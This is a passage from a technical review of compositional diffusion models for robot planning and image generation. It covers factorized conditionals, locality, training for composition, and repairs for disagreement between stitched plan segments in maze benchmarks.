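*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding scores can sample a combination exactly even when it lies entirely outside the data of every model, which seems to conflict with the objection. The paper's motivating example is a set of image models that each generate a single object at one location. Adding their scores can produce a picture with several objects, which none of the models could generate alone.

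The proof requires factorized conditionals, the case from the previous section in which the prior, or background, splits into independent blocks and each condition changes only its own. To state this exactly, divide the numbers in the plan into blocks $B_0, B_1, \dots, B_n$ that do not overlap, and write $\tau_{B_j}$ for the numbers in block $B_j$ and $\tau_{\text{rest}}$ for all the others. The background distribution $p$ and the conditional distributions $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are factorized conditionals if

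$$p(\tau) = \prod_{j=0}^{n} p(\tau_{B_j}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_j(\tau) = p_j(\tau_{B_j})\;p(\tau_{\text{rest}}).$$

Everything in the ratio $p_j/p$ then cancels except block $B_j$, so the combination is

$$p(\tau)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p_j(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = p(\tau_{B_0})\prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j(\tau_{B_j}).$$

Each block then has exactly the distribution that its own condition gives it. Diffusion adds independent noise to every number, so independent blocks stay independent, and the noised distributions are also factorized conditionals with the same blocks. Combining the noised distributions therefore gives the same result as noising the combination. Ordinary denoising needs this equality, which generally fails, to hold at every noise level.

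For example, in the Gaussian test with a prior variance of 1, the first condition's horizontal variance is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$ at the noise level where $\sigma_i^2 = 0.5$. The second condition and the prior both have a horizontal variance of 1 at that level. The summed horizontal score is $-x/5.5 - x + x = -x/5.5$, which is the score of the noised target.

The proof also covers conditions that act on perpendicular directions instead of separate coordinates, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. Bradley and colleagues tested this with pictures of coloured objects on a grey background. Yellow objects differ from the background mainly in the blue channel, so the theory predicts they will combine with objects whose blue channel resembles the background's. Yellow combined with blue, cyan and magenta, but not with brown, gray, green or red. More elaborate samplers also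 failed on the colours that did not combine.

The choice of background matters too. With an empty scene as the background, adding single-object models produced several objects, although quality fell as the number grew, partly because objects cast shadows on each other. With the average of all the single-object pictures as the background, the same models often produced no objects. Using this average corresponds to dividing by the trajectory prior, as Decision Diffuser does. The average background worked much better when each training picture had one to five objects, because a picture with one specified object then looked like an ordinary picture everywhere else.

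Bradley and colleagues assume perfectly known scores, so their theorem rules out sampling error but not score estimation error. This explains how Soiffer and colleagues could find large errors in a case the theorem covers.

### Scores that depend only on nearby inputs

The same Gaussian test suggests how a network could also avoid the second error. The correct horizontal score depends only on the horizontal position. Large horizontal positions are common in the first condition's data and large vertical ones in the second's, but the two rarely occur together. A network that computed the horizontal score from the horizontal position alone would not have to extrapolate, but an ordinary network receives both positions, and its training doesn't stop it from using the irrelevant one.

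Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, makes this idea precise using local conditional scores, whose value at each pixel depends only on a limited set of pixels and conditions. Bradley proves that a distribution splits into independent blocks, each governed by its own condition, exactly when the score in each block depends only on that block and that condition. One direction follows from factorized conditionals. For the other, if the score in one block does not change with the values in another, the log-density must be a sum of separate functions, one per block, so the density is a product. When the split is only approximate, the error shrinks as noise increases. Bradley suggests that a model could therefore get the overall layout right early in denoising, even if the details don't split so neatly.

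To test the idea, Bradley trained models on 1.5 million pictures of one to three simple objects, then asked them for pictures with more. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could produce. The criterion was generous, requiring only that at least half the pictures contain the requested number and that at least 90% fall short by no more than two.

| How the model received the locations | Ordinary network | Network restricted to local inputs |
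|---|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 7 | not tested |
| A grid marking one object, chosen at random | 2 | 9 |
| A list of every object's coordinates | 3 | 9 |

The restricted network denoises small patches of the picture and receives only the location labels inside each patch. After training on pictures with a single object, it could generate pictures with five, whereas the ordinary network generated only one object. Since both networks had the same training data, the results are good evidence that architecture can determine whether a model extrapolates. But Bradley knew in advance that nearby pixels and labels were the ones that mattered. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, Bradley found little such structure in the pixels and only suggestive signs of it inside the network.

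### Where the planning experiments fall

We can only infer how these results apply to plans, because none of the planning papers in the earlier sections measured whether its terms factorize. Conditions on different rows of the plan, such as route and grip, come close to the exact case, and so can conditions on different times. If neighbouring positions have a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else links them, the correlation falls to 0.59 for positions five steps apart and 0.04 for positions 30 steps apart, so conditions on the two ends of a long plan would be almost independent. The correlation may last longer in real recordings, because a robot that sets off with a box is probably heading for a particular place.

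The theorem doesn't cover conditions on the same state, such as "ends at the door" and "stays dry". For these, we still need to check whether plans that meet both are common in the data used to train each term.

| Experiment | What the terms share | Do the combined plans resemble each term's data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending between two circles (Decision Diffuser) | The final position | Yes, the ring satisfies both labels | 91.3% |
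| Ten obstacles after training on six | The whole path | Yes, a path that avoids ten obstacles avoids any six of them | 98.8% |
| Three blocks in order, one tower (Decision Diffuser) | The blocks' final heights | Probably, since every demonstration built a tower | 60.3% |
| Six triangles after training on up to four | The triangles' positions | Only partly, since the tray is more crowded | 60 to 80% |
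| Two gaits at once (Decision Diffuser) | The legs at every moment | No | Alternating gaits |

None of these experiments fits the exact case, because their terms act on shared states. The successful ones seem to work because the combined plans lie within each term's data. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the obstacle and triangle planners could try several candidates. Still, the pattern is consistent with the Gaussian tests, where summing did little harm as long as the target lay inside the data.

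Chains of segments are closer to the exact case. Each segment's model handles only a short stretch of the plan, which can resemble its training data even if the whole plan doesn't. In *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, for example, 82 of the 100 test tasks are new pairs of start and goal, but their fragments should all resemble the training data. The exception is the overlap between segments, where two models act on the same states.

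### Training designed for composition

Soiffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to "vanilla" models, which are trained with standard objectives and not designed for composition, and they suggest changing the architecture or the training instead of the sampler. Standard training does seem to be part of the problem. *CoInD* (2025) reports that ordinary conditional models learn false dependencies between attributes even when the training data cover all combinations evenly, and it adds a penalty for these dependencies to the training objective.

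Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Diffusion Policies*, tested training of this kind on a simulated racing drone. A task has two factors, the track and the size of the gates. One network learns both, with each factor hidden at random during training, and the planner adds one correction per factor to the unconditional score. By Bayes' rule, the error of this sum at any noise level is

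$$\nabla \log \frac{p(z_1, z_2 \mid \tau^i)}{p(z_1 \mid \tau^i)\;p(z_2 \mid \tau^i)},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the factors and $\tau^i$ is the noisy plan. The error is zero if the factors are independent given the noisy plan. Mitra and colleagues expect this to hold roughly, because the track determines the drone's direction and the gate size its speed. They prove that the error stays small if the logarithm of this ratio is small and not too sharply curved. An engineer can also estimate the error by comparing the sum with the network's output when it receives both factors. On average this difference was 0.45 for training tasks and 1.08 for new combinations, although the network's output for a new combination is itself an extrapolation.

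With the summed scores, the drone passed 26 of 30 gates (87%) on combinations absent from training. Separately trained networks combined by the same rule passed 10%, and a model trained directly on the new tasks passed them all. When Mitra and colleagues made the factors interact in the expert data, the summed scores' success fell to 37%, while the same network given both factors at once was unaffected. That network also did about as well as the sum when the training data covered many combinations, and better when the data covered few. The improvement therefore came from the training rather than from adding scores. With only enough training tasks to show each factor value at least once, hiding factors during training raised success from 3–16% to 36–50%.

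Another approach is to train the components to divide up the work. Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Different*, found that when a robot policy learns as a sum of four networks, the four become near copies of one another. They then penalised overlap between the networks' noise predictions. In a two-dimensional toy task, this led two networks to specialise in horizontal and vertical movement. Reusing one of them along each axis solved a three-dimensional version of the task 99% of the time, up from 0%, with no further training.

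The gains on robots were smaller. The penalty raised average success from 17.8% to 23.2% on one set of simulated kitchen tasks, but on another benchmark the best setting with the penalty scored 55.3%, compared with 56.1% without it. With the penalty, a real arm flipped a cup in 19 of 25 attempts, up from 15. One reason may be that the penalty only approximates the condition in the theory. Bradley and colleagues show that with factorized conditionals, the differences between each conditional score and the background score are perpendicular to each other. Laprevotte and colleagues have no background model and penalise overlap between the raw predictions.

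Not every change to training helps. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), an image model received its conditions through an encoder designed to keep the attributes separate, but its accuracy on unseen combinations barely improved. Longer training didn't raise it.

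## Why neighbouring segments disagree and which repairs work

Mode-averaging happens when neighbouring segments follow different routes and the planner averages the states they share. If one segment passes a puddle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot drives through the middle.

### Two routes and six segments

In a common toy problem, the training data are short sequences of numbers that stay near +1 or near −1, so a valid long plan has to stay on one side throughout. Suppose the clean estimate for a shared state is +1 in one segment and −1 in its neighbour. Both segments contain the same noisy value for that state, and the clean estimate is a linear function of the predicted noise, so averaging the two noise predictions also averages the two clean estimates. The planner therefore steers the state towards 0, where there are no data.

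If each segment picks its side by tossing a fair coin, two neighbours agree half the time. Six segments have five joints, so all neighbours agree with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 3%. Real planners do better because neighbours influence each other during denoising. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* reports that 27% of CompDiffuser's plans were valid on a version of the toy problem with 12-state plans, even though its network takes the neighbours' noisy states as input.

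In a maze, a plan is valid if it crosses no wall. The same paper shows 20 CompDiffuser plans for each of the five test routes in the giant ant maze, and between 15% and 60% of them were valid, depending on the route. In *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that wrote DiffCollage) examined the plan that CompDiffuser selects from 40 candidates before the ant starts to move, and found that only 28% were valid. In 64% of the plans, at least one segment already crossed a wall before the program blended the overlaps. In another 10%, every segment was valid and the blending created the crossing. With the point agent, a segment already crossed a wall in 27% of the plans, and the blending created the crossing in another 23%.

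In the ant maze, only a minority of the failures are clashes between segments that are each valid alone, which is how people usually describe mode-averaging. In the rest, a segment probably cuts through a wall to connect neighbours that follow different routes.

Four planners published in 2026 repair the problem while the trained network stays fixed, and each starts from a different diagnosis.

### Searching over many plans

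For Mishra and colleagues, the sampler's mistake is to commit to one combination of routes when the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Their planner, Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search (CDGS), uses overlap averaging but denoises a whole batch of plans together. At each noise level it does the following:

1. It denoises every plan by one level, adds the noise back, and repeats this several times. Each round lets information cross another joint, so distant segments can start to influence each other.
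2. It computes the clean estimate of every plan and estimates how likely each segment is under the short model.
3. It keeps the best few plans, copies them to refill the batch, and moves down to the next noise level.

Exact likelihoods are expensive to compute for a diffusion model, so CDGS uses a substitute. It takes a segment of the clean estimate and runs the denoiser backwards, which turns the segment into noise without any randomness. If the segment resembles the training data, the network's noise prediction changes smoothly along the way. If the segment goes through a wall, the prediction changes abruptly as the path bends towards the places where noisy training data lie. The program adds up these changes over the noise levels,

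$$g(\tau_k) = \sum_i \left\lVert \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(\tau_k^{i-1}, i)}{\partial i} \right\rVert ,$$

and prefers plans whose segments have a low total.

Mishra and colleagues also tested CDGS on a robot arm that has to choose both its skills and its movements. Here the competing modes are different sequences of skills. Without pruning, the averaged plans included a robot putting down a hook it had never picked up, and a cube moving under a rack where no feasible push could put it. The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 attempts. The planners in the last two columns have more help. One searches a hand-written description of the skills and then optimises the movements, and the other is GSC with the correct order of skills.

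| Task | Steps | Averaging and resampling | CDGS | Search over skill orders | GSC, order supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook reach 1 | 4 | 24 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Hook reach 2 | 5 | 12 | 58 | 70 | 80 |
| Push 1 | 4 | 12 | 84 | 76 | 88 |
| Push 2 | 7 | 0 | 48 | 70 | 64 |
| Replace a cube 1 | 4 | 11 | 42 | 0 | 82 |
| Replace a cube 2 | 7 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 48 |

According to its abstract, CDGS matches "oracle performance" on seven manipulation tasks. The results table lists six, and on all of them CDGS scores between 4 and 40 points below GSC with the correct order. The result is still impressive, because CDGS had to find the order itself. In the last two tasks, the robot has to move a blue cube before it can put a red one in its place, and the conventional search never managed this.

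Pruning accounts for most of the gain. But on the longest tasks, Mishra and colleagues found that neither a larger batch nor more resampling was enough alone. Pruning cannot help if no candidate has a consistent sequence of skills.

### Steering plans towards likely regions

CDGS discards bad plans, while Refining Compositional Diffusion (RCD) tries to improve each plan as it forms. RCD relies on the fact that a diffusion model reconstructs familiar data better than unfamiliar data. At each denoising step it computes the clean estimate $\hat\tau$ of the whole plan, adds a moderate amount of noise to it, denoises every segment again in a single step, and merges the results by averaging the overlaps. This gives a reconstruction $\hat\tau^{\text{rec}}$. The program then computes

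$$\mathcal{E} = \lVert \hat\tau - \hat\tau^{\text{rec}} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lVert \hat\tau_k - \hat\tau_{k+1} \rVert^2_{\text{overlap}} ,$$

where $\hat\tau_k$ is the reconstruction of segment $k$, the second sum compares neighbours only on the states they share, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The gradient of $\mathcal{E}$ with respect to the noisy plan, with its sign reversed, becomes a guidance term.

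Suppose the recordings contain only the values +1 and −1, equally often, and the denoiser is perfect. At the noise level where $\sigma_i^2 = 0.2$, the average squared reconstruction error is 0.07 for a valid state at +1 and 0.63 for an invalid state at 0. The error at 0 is large because the noise tips the state to one side, and the denoiser then moves it most of the way to +1 or −1. With too much noise, the error no longer identifies the invalid state. At $\sigma_i^2 = 0.5$ the errors are 0.45 and 0.39, so the invalid state looks slightly better than the valid one. Longer segments can tolerate more noise because all their states carry evidence of the same choice. In the giant ant maze, RCD's success rate stayed between 81% and 89% as the added noise ranged from 10% to 60% of the way up the schedule.

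The second term penalizes some disagreements that the first does not. Suppose a shared state is 0 in the plan, but one segment reconstructs it as +1 and the next as −1. The merged reconstruction is 0, which matches the plan exactly, so the first term is zero, but the squared difference between the neighbours is 4.

To check whether these quantities identify bad plans, *Refining Compositional Diffusion* sorted 100 unguided CompDiffuser plans for the giant ant maze by $\mathcal{E}$. Valid plans made up 95% of the fifth with the lowest values and 5% of the fifth with the highest. Disagreement in the overlaps detected invalid plans better than the reconstruction error did. When a valid plan was paired with an invalid one, the invalid plan had the higher disagreement in 92% of pairs and the higher reconstruction error in 83%.

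As guidance, however, the overlap term alone left success in the giant point and ant mazes at 59% and 56%, the same as with no guidance. The reconstruction term alone raised these figures to 95% and 79%, and the two together raised them to 100% and 89%. Pushing neighbouring segments to agree doesn't make the plan feasible, because they can agree on a state inside a wall.

Mishra and colleagues had considered reconstruction error for CDGS and rejected it. In a one-dimensional test with three separate ranges of valid values, they fully noised values from the middle range and then denoised them. Many ended up in one of the outer ranges, so their large reconstruction errors wrongly marked them as bad. RCD adds less noise, and the maze results suggest that it mostly avoids this problem. The theory supports RCD less closely than the experiments do. The weighted reconstruction error, summed over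 all noise levels, gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, but RCD uses only one level. The likelihood is also that of the stitched model, which may not match real long plans.

### Restoring the missing boundary term

Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the update itself, which is generally not the gradient of any function, in both CompDiffuser and planners that average overlaps. CompDiffuser's prediction for a segment depends on its neighbours' boundary states, but nothing in the update makes those states respond to the segment.

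Their planner, the Energy-based Compositional Diffuser (ECD), starts from an energy for each segment:

$$E_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma_i^2}\,\lVert y_k - \mu_k(c_k) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $y_k$ contains the segment's noisy states, $c_k$ the boundary states from its neighbours, and $\mu_k(c_k)$ the network's prediction of where the segment should be, given that boundary. (The full version also has weights, so that shared states don't count twice.) ECD sums these energies over the segments. Differentiating one of them gives two forces:

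$$-\frac{\partial E_k}{\partial y_k} = -\frac{y_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad -\frac{\partial E_k}{\partial c_k} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\left(\frac{\partial \mu_k}{\partial c_k}\right)^{\!\top}(y_k - \mu_k).$$

The left term pulls the segment towards its prediction, which CompDiffuser does too. The right term, which Sun and colleagues call the boundary reaction, pushes the boundary towards values that would have predicted the segment better. CompDiffuser omits the right term.

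An invented prediction rule, $\mu(c) = \tanh(3c)$, shows when the reaction matters. The rule predicts that a segment is on the same side as its boundary. Suppose the segment is at −1 and the boundary has not yet settled and is at 0.2. Leaving out the factor $1/\sigma_i^2$, the reaction on the boundary is −3.3, a strong push towards the segment's side. If the boundary has already settled at +1, the reaction is only −0.06, because the prediction hardly changes with $c$ there. The reaction can therefore prevent a conflict much more easily than it can undo one. In the ant-maze example that Sun and colleagues illustrate, ECD's candidate plans settled on one route about a fifth of the way through denoising, while CompDiffuser's stayed scattered until about 70% of the way through.

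The exact reaction requires differentiating through the network at every step. ECD instead assumes that each state depends directly only on the states just before and after it, so it only has to solve a system of equations, which takes time proportional to the length of the plan. This approximation is least accurate when the noise is high, which is also when undecided boundaries are most common. The loss seems small in practice. In their table, Sun and colleagues report success rates of 86% with the exact term and 84% with the approximation in the giant point maze, and 82% with either in the ant maze. Their text gives different figures, 92% against 91% and 89% against 87%, but the gap is at most two points in both.

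Two things weaken the link between this theory and the results. First, ECD runs CompDiffuser's update and then adds the energy's gradient as a correction, so the combined update is still not the gradient of a function. Second, the energy measures consistency, not validity. In the example above, a segment and boundary both at 0 have zero energy, since $\tanh(0) = 0$. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their energy is better read as a measure of compatibility than as the likelihood of a long plan.

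### Correlating the starting noise

Zhang and colleagues change only the random numbers from which denoising starts. Planners normally draw each segment's starting noise independently, but the network doesn't require this. It needs each segment's noise, taken separately, to be standard Gaussian. Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition (MCDC) meets that requirement while making neighbouring segments start from similar noise:

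$$\epsilon_k = \sqrt{\rho_g}\;\epsilon_{\text{all}} + \sum_{e \ni k}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_l}{d_k}}\;\epsilon_e + \sqrt{1-\rho_g-\rho_l}\;\epsilon_{k,\text{own}} .$$

All the segments share $\epsilon_{\text{all}}$. The two segments at joint $e$ share $\epsilon_e$, and only segment $k$ uses $\epsilon_{k,\text{own}}$. The number of joints $d_k$ is 2 for a segment inside the chain and 1 at either end. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so each $\epsilon_k$ is still standard Gaussian. Two neighbours $j$ and $k$ have a correlation of

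$$\chi = \rho_g + \frac{\rho_l}{\sqrt{d_j d_k}} .$$

To see what this does to route choices, suppose a segment goes to +1 if a certain combination of its starting noise is positive and to −1 if it is negative. For two Gaussian numbers with correlation $\chi$, the probability of having the same sign is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\chi .$$

The chance that two neighbouring segments agree is 1/2 with no correlation and 2/3 with $\chi = 0.5$, because $\arcsin 0.5 = \pi/6$. If we treat the joints as independent, this raises the chance that all five pairs in a six-segment plan agree from 3% to roughly 13%.

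With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used ($\rho_g = 0.15$ and $\rho_l = 0.8$), the same calculation gives about 6% instead of 0.4% for nine segments in the giant ant maze. The measured share of valid plans rose much more, from 28% to 85%, and in the giant point maze it rose from 51% to 85%. The formula correctly predicts an increase, but it leaves out the influence that neighbours continue to have on each other during denoising and the selection of the best of 40 candidates. It also assumes that the same combination of noise values decides the route in both segments. The shared noise has the shape of a whole segment, so it links the tenth state of one segment with the tenth state of the next, not the two copies of a shared state. MCDC must therefore work by giving neighbours a similar overall tendency.

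Most of the benefit comes from the noise that neighbouring segments share. With this noise alone, success rates in the giant point and ant mazes were 73% and 72%, compared with 68% and 65% for CompDiffuser. With only the noise common to all segments, they were 63% and 62%, slightly worse than CompDiffuser. Using both gave 78% and 77%. Stronger coupling doesn't always help. In the point maze, with $\rho_g = 0.15$, raising $\rho_l$ from 0.70 to 0.85 lowered the success rate from 79% to 73%.

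### Success and running time on the giant mazes

The table gives success rates in per cent in OGBench's giant stitch mazes, with planning time in seconds in brackets where the paper reports it. Each column comes from one paper, so each row shows how much the papers' results differ for the same planner.

| Maze and planner | Mishra and colleagues | *Refining Compositional Diffusion* | Sun and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
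|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, overlap averaging | – | – | 39 (5) | – |
| Point, CompDiffuser | – | 69 (8.0) | 77 (8) | 68 (10.4) |
| Point, CDGS | 87 | 74 (44.7) | 69 (14) | 72 (58.1) |
| Point, RCD | – | 100 (4.9) | – | – |
| Point, ECD | – | – | 84 (8) | – |
| Point, MCDC | – | – | – | 78 (10.3) |
| Ant, overlap averaging | – | – | 36 (20) | – |
| Ant, CompDiffuser | – | 67 (8.9) | 72 (17) | 65 (11.6) |
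| Ant, CDGS | 85 | 83 (56.7) | 78 (46) | 78 (73.7) |
| Ant, RCD | – | 89 (4.6) | – | 75 |
| Ant, ECD | – | – | 82 (25) | 81 |
| Ant, MCDC | – | – | – | 77 (10.9) |

Running times are comparable only within a column, because each paper used a different graphics processor and Sun and colleagues counted all the planning in an episode. CDGS is the slowest planner in every column with running times. The figures from Sun and colleagues are for four rounds of resampling. With eight rounds, CDGS took 168 seconds in the ant maze and succeeded 82% of the time, and ECD matched that rate in 25 seconds. RCD is faster than CompDiffuser despite its extra calculations, because it denoises all the segments in one batch, whereas CompDiffuser's best version denoises them in order.

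The success rates need more caution. CDGS reached 87% in the point maze in the paper that introduced it, but between 69% and 74% when three other groups ran it. RCD reached 89% in the ant maze in its own paper and 75% in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, who didn't test it in the point maze, so its perfect score there has no independent check among these papers. For overlap averaging, Sun and colleagues measured 39% and 36%, while Luo and colleagues found 29% and 20%. These gaps are too large to be explained by differences between random seeds, which are typically two to five points, and probably come from different trained networks and settings.

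The giant humanoid maze is the most awkward case. CompDiffuser originally scored about two thirds there, which Mishra and colleagues list as 64%. Reruns by later groups scored lower, at 44% in *Refining Compositional Diffusion* and 42% in Zhang and colleagues' paper. All the repairs except CDGS, which scored 35% and 38% in those two papers, beat the rerun CompDiffuser, but none reached its original score, and the best repair, RCD, scored 62%. None of the papers reports running times for this maze.

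### Which diagnosis fits best

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that neighbouring segments settle into routes separately, early in denoising. MCDC is the cleanest test because it changes only the starting noise, and the share of valid plans in the ant maze tripled. ECD also settles on one route early, which fits this explanation.

It is much less clear that plans fail because the stitched score is not a gradient. The mathematics is correct, but RCD and MCDC both keep a score with this defect and make far better plans than CompDiffuser. Zhang and colleagues compared RCD and ECD under the same conditions. RCD did better in the large ant maze (91% against 79%), the large humanoid maze (72% against 57%) and the giant humanoid maze (53% against 46%), while ECD did better in the giant ant maze (81% against 75%). Sun and colleagues report no version of ECD with the pull towards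 the prediction but without the boundary reaction, so we can't tell how much of ECD's gain comes from the missing term.

A good plan needs a route that the data support as well as neighbouring segments that agree. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, CDGS almost never spoiled a plan by blending valid segments, yet 44% of its plans in the giant point maze contained a segment that crossed a wall. This is consistent with the failure of RCD's overlap term when used alone.

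Simple checking solves part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues used the maze map to reject candidates that crossed walls, CompDiffuser's success rate rose from 68% to 72% in the giant point maze and from 65% to 74% in the giant ant maze. MCDC did better than both versions of CompDiffuser without the check, and reached 81% and 85% with it. But the check requires a map, which the planners otherwise don't have.

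The repairs work at different points in the sampler, so a planner can use more than one. Zhang and colleagues added MCDC's starting noise to each of the other three.

| Giant maze and planner | Alone | With MCDC's noise | MCDC only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, CDGS | 72 | 83 | 78 |
| Ant, CDGS | 78 | 83 | 77 |
| Ant, RCD | 75 | 88 | 77 |
| Ant, ECD | 81 | 83 | 77 |
| Humanoid, RCD | 53 | 58 | 55 |
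| Humanoid, ECD | 46 | 56 | 55 |

Every combination did better than either of its parts, but the gains over the better part range from 2 to 11 points, and several are within the variation between seeds. In the large mazes, MCDC with ECD scored slightly lower than MCDC alone. None of the four papers combines CDGS, RCD and ECD with one another.

The repairs also don't replace a network trained for stitching. Adding RCD to plain overlap averaging raised success in the giant point maze from 28% to 51%, whereas RCD reached 100% with CompDiffuser's conditioning on neighbouring segments.

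Better plans help only as far as the robot can follow them. To test this, *Refining Compositional Diffusion* gave the low-level controllers real recorded paths instead of generated ones. The ant's controller came within one unit of the end of the path 93% of the time, and 30% of the time when its input was camera images. In AntSoccer, the ball finished within one unit of the right place in only 33% of attempts, although it had moved just two to five units in the recordings.

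## Whether the goals reached are really unseen in training

CompDiffuser and the planners that improve on it reach most of the goals in OGBench's giant mazes, although no recording there covers more than four cells. People call these goals unseen, but the word can mean at least four things, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

### Four senses of "unseen"

A goal can be unseen because its pairing with the start is new. The robot may often have set off from the kitchen and often arrived at the door, but never in the same recording. The sequence can also be new, as when the robot has to fetch a box, deliver it and go back for another, but the recordings only show it fetching or carrying. The combination of conditions can be new, as when the robot has to end at the door, stay dry and hold the box level, and no recording meets all three conditions. A goal can also require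 new states, such as being in a room the robot has never entered.

When only the pairing or the sequence is new, the recordings can contain every fragment of the plan, so the planner only has to recombine them. New states require it to extrapolate. A new conjunction may require recombination or extrapolation, depending on whether plans that meet all the conditions pass through recorded states.

It is often unclear which of these a benchmark tests. In *What Do You Need for Diverse Trajectory Composition in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) criticise D4RL, the source of Janner and colleagues' mazes, because its recordings contain the start-goal pairs used for testing. They also object that OGBench has very few starts and goals, and that existing datasets don't list which fragments their recordings contain. The table sorts the main experiments by what was new at test time.

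| Experiment | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, mazes with changing goals | Possibly nothing | 129 (expert = 100) |
| *Compositional Visual Planning*, held-out tasks | Pairing | 54% |
| CompDiffuser, giant mazes | Pairing and length | 65 to 68% |
| GSC, nine manipulation tasks | Sequence of skills | 18 to 84% |
| Ten obstacles after training on six | Conjunction | 98.8% |
| Racing drone, new track and gate size together | Conjunction | 87% of gates |
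| Decision Diffuser, groups of constraints | Conjunction of labels, perhaps not of block positions | 60 to 67% |

Planners can clearly handle new pairings. They can also handle new sequences, but less reliably when the sequences are long. New conjunctions work when the combined plans resemble each term's training data, and Soiffer and colleagues found large errors when the plans don't. None of these experiments shows a planner succeeding in new states. Janner and colleagues come closest. They say their block-stacking robot reaches states missing from its training data, but they did not measure how far those states were from the recorded ones.

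### Straight paths and V-shaped plans

The earliest evidence of recombination is a small test in the Diffuser paper. Janner and colleagues trained the model only on straight trajectories. When the start lay on one line and the goal on another, Diffuser produced a V-shaped plan that followed the first line to the crossing and then turned onto the second. They show this in a figure and report no success rate.

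They explain it by the network's receptive field, the stretch of the plan that can influence the network's output for one timestep. Diffuser's network uses convolutions, which are small filters that slide along the columns of the plan. If its receptive field is small, a single denoising step makes each state consistent only with its neighbours, and information takes many steps to cross the whole plan. For example, if each state depends on the five columns on either side, a change at one end of a 100-column plan needs 20 steps to reach the other end.

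In the V-shaped plan, the windows near the start therefore look like pieces of the first recorded line, and those near the goal look like pieces of the second. Only the few windows around the bend differ from the recordings, and while the plan is noisy, the network can hardly tell a slight bend from a straight path. A network that processed the whole plan at once could learn that these two ends never occur together, and would tend to pull the plan back towards one of the recorded lines.

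However, Clark and Shkurti found that the standard Diffuser network does not have a small receptive field, because it is a U-Net, which repeatedly halves the length of the plan before expanding it again. After three halvings, a filter three columns wide covers 24 columns of the original plan. Diffuser does produce V-shaped plans, but Janner and colleagues' explanation for them does not fit the network they used.

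### Which properties let a network recombine

Clark and Shkurti studied two network properties, locality and shift equivariance. A local network has a small receptive field. If a network is shift equivariant, moving the whole plan a few columns later moves the output by the same amount and doesn't otherwise change it. Shift equivariance matters because a useful fragment may occur at a different time in the new plan. If the robot always reached a junction around column 60 in the recordings, a network that uses the column number may fail to plan a turn there at column 20.

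Halving the sequence breaks shift equivariance as well as locality. To show this, Clark and Shkurti gave the U-Net an empty sequence with a patch of random noise in the middle, then moved the patch 40 columns along. The U-Net's output for the patch changed substantially. They therefore built Eq-Net, a stack of small convolutions that never shortens the sequence. Eq-Net's output for the patch stayed the same.

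The main test used about 200 recorded random walks between points on the edge of a grid of obstacles. The recordings left 11 pairs of edge points unconnected. For each of these pairs, 500 plans were sampled, with the start and goal fixed by inpainting. A plan succeeded if it reached the goal in one continuous path without hitting an obstacle.

| Network | Local | Shift equivariant | Success on unseen pairs |
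|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | No | No | 0% |
| U-Net, trained on randomly shifted recordings | No | Approximately | Close to 0% |
| Eq-Net with column numbers added | Yes | No | About 11% |
| Eq-Net | Yes | Yes | 83.3% |

Clark and Shkurti controlled which pairs the recordings contained, so their results are some of the cleanest evidence for new pairings. As in Bradley's tests with pictures, the network's design determined the result. Locality mattered more than shift equivariance, but neither was enough alone.

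Making Eq-Net more local slightly lowered its success rate. In a version of the task with a fixed start and goal, Clark and Shkurti varied how quickly the filters widen from layer to layer. Going from the widest filters to the narrowest raised the share of generated routes that were absent from the training data from 51% to 97%, and lowered the share of plans that succeeded from 99.1% to 96.5%. Too small a receptive field makes plans less reliable because the network generates each stretch of path using too little of its surroundings.

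More data can make up for a less suitable design. On a maze with more than 700,000 possible routes, Eq-Net began to produce new routes after about 56 recordings. A diffusion transformer, which processes all the columns together, needed about 560, and the U-Net needed about 5,600. Clark and Shkurti present evidence that the U-Net's effective receptive field shrinks as the training data grow. Most OGBench datasets have between 1,000 and 5,000 recordings, which may be too few for a U-Net that plans the whole route to recombine parts of them. But these thresholds come from one simple maze and will differ elsewhere.

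Replanning also helps a planner recombine training trajectories, because each new plan starts from the current state and ignores how the robot got there. Clark and Shkurti compared a frequently replanning U-Net with an Eq-Net that never replanned, giving both the same number of network calls. The Eq-Net found as many distinct routes as the U-Net, or slightly more. Without replanning, the U-Net produced no new routes at any sampling temperature that still gave usable plans, even though higher temperatures add randomness.

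O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025), in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, tested similar ideas on a simulated robot arm. Their Flow Planner uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The recordings form a cross, each joining opposite sides. At test time the arm had to connect sides that no recording joined. The program fixed the first and last states by inpainting, and the stitching error measures how far the neighbouring planned states were from those fixed states, so lower is better.

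| Version | Stitching error |
|---|---|
| Flow Planner (U-Net, inpainted start and goal, action noise) | 0.16 |
| Transformer instead of U-Net | 0.30 |
| Start and goal as extra network inputs instead of inpainting | 0.71 |
| Transformer with start and goal as extra inputs | 1.73 |
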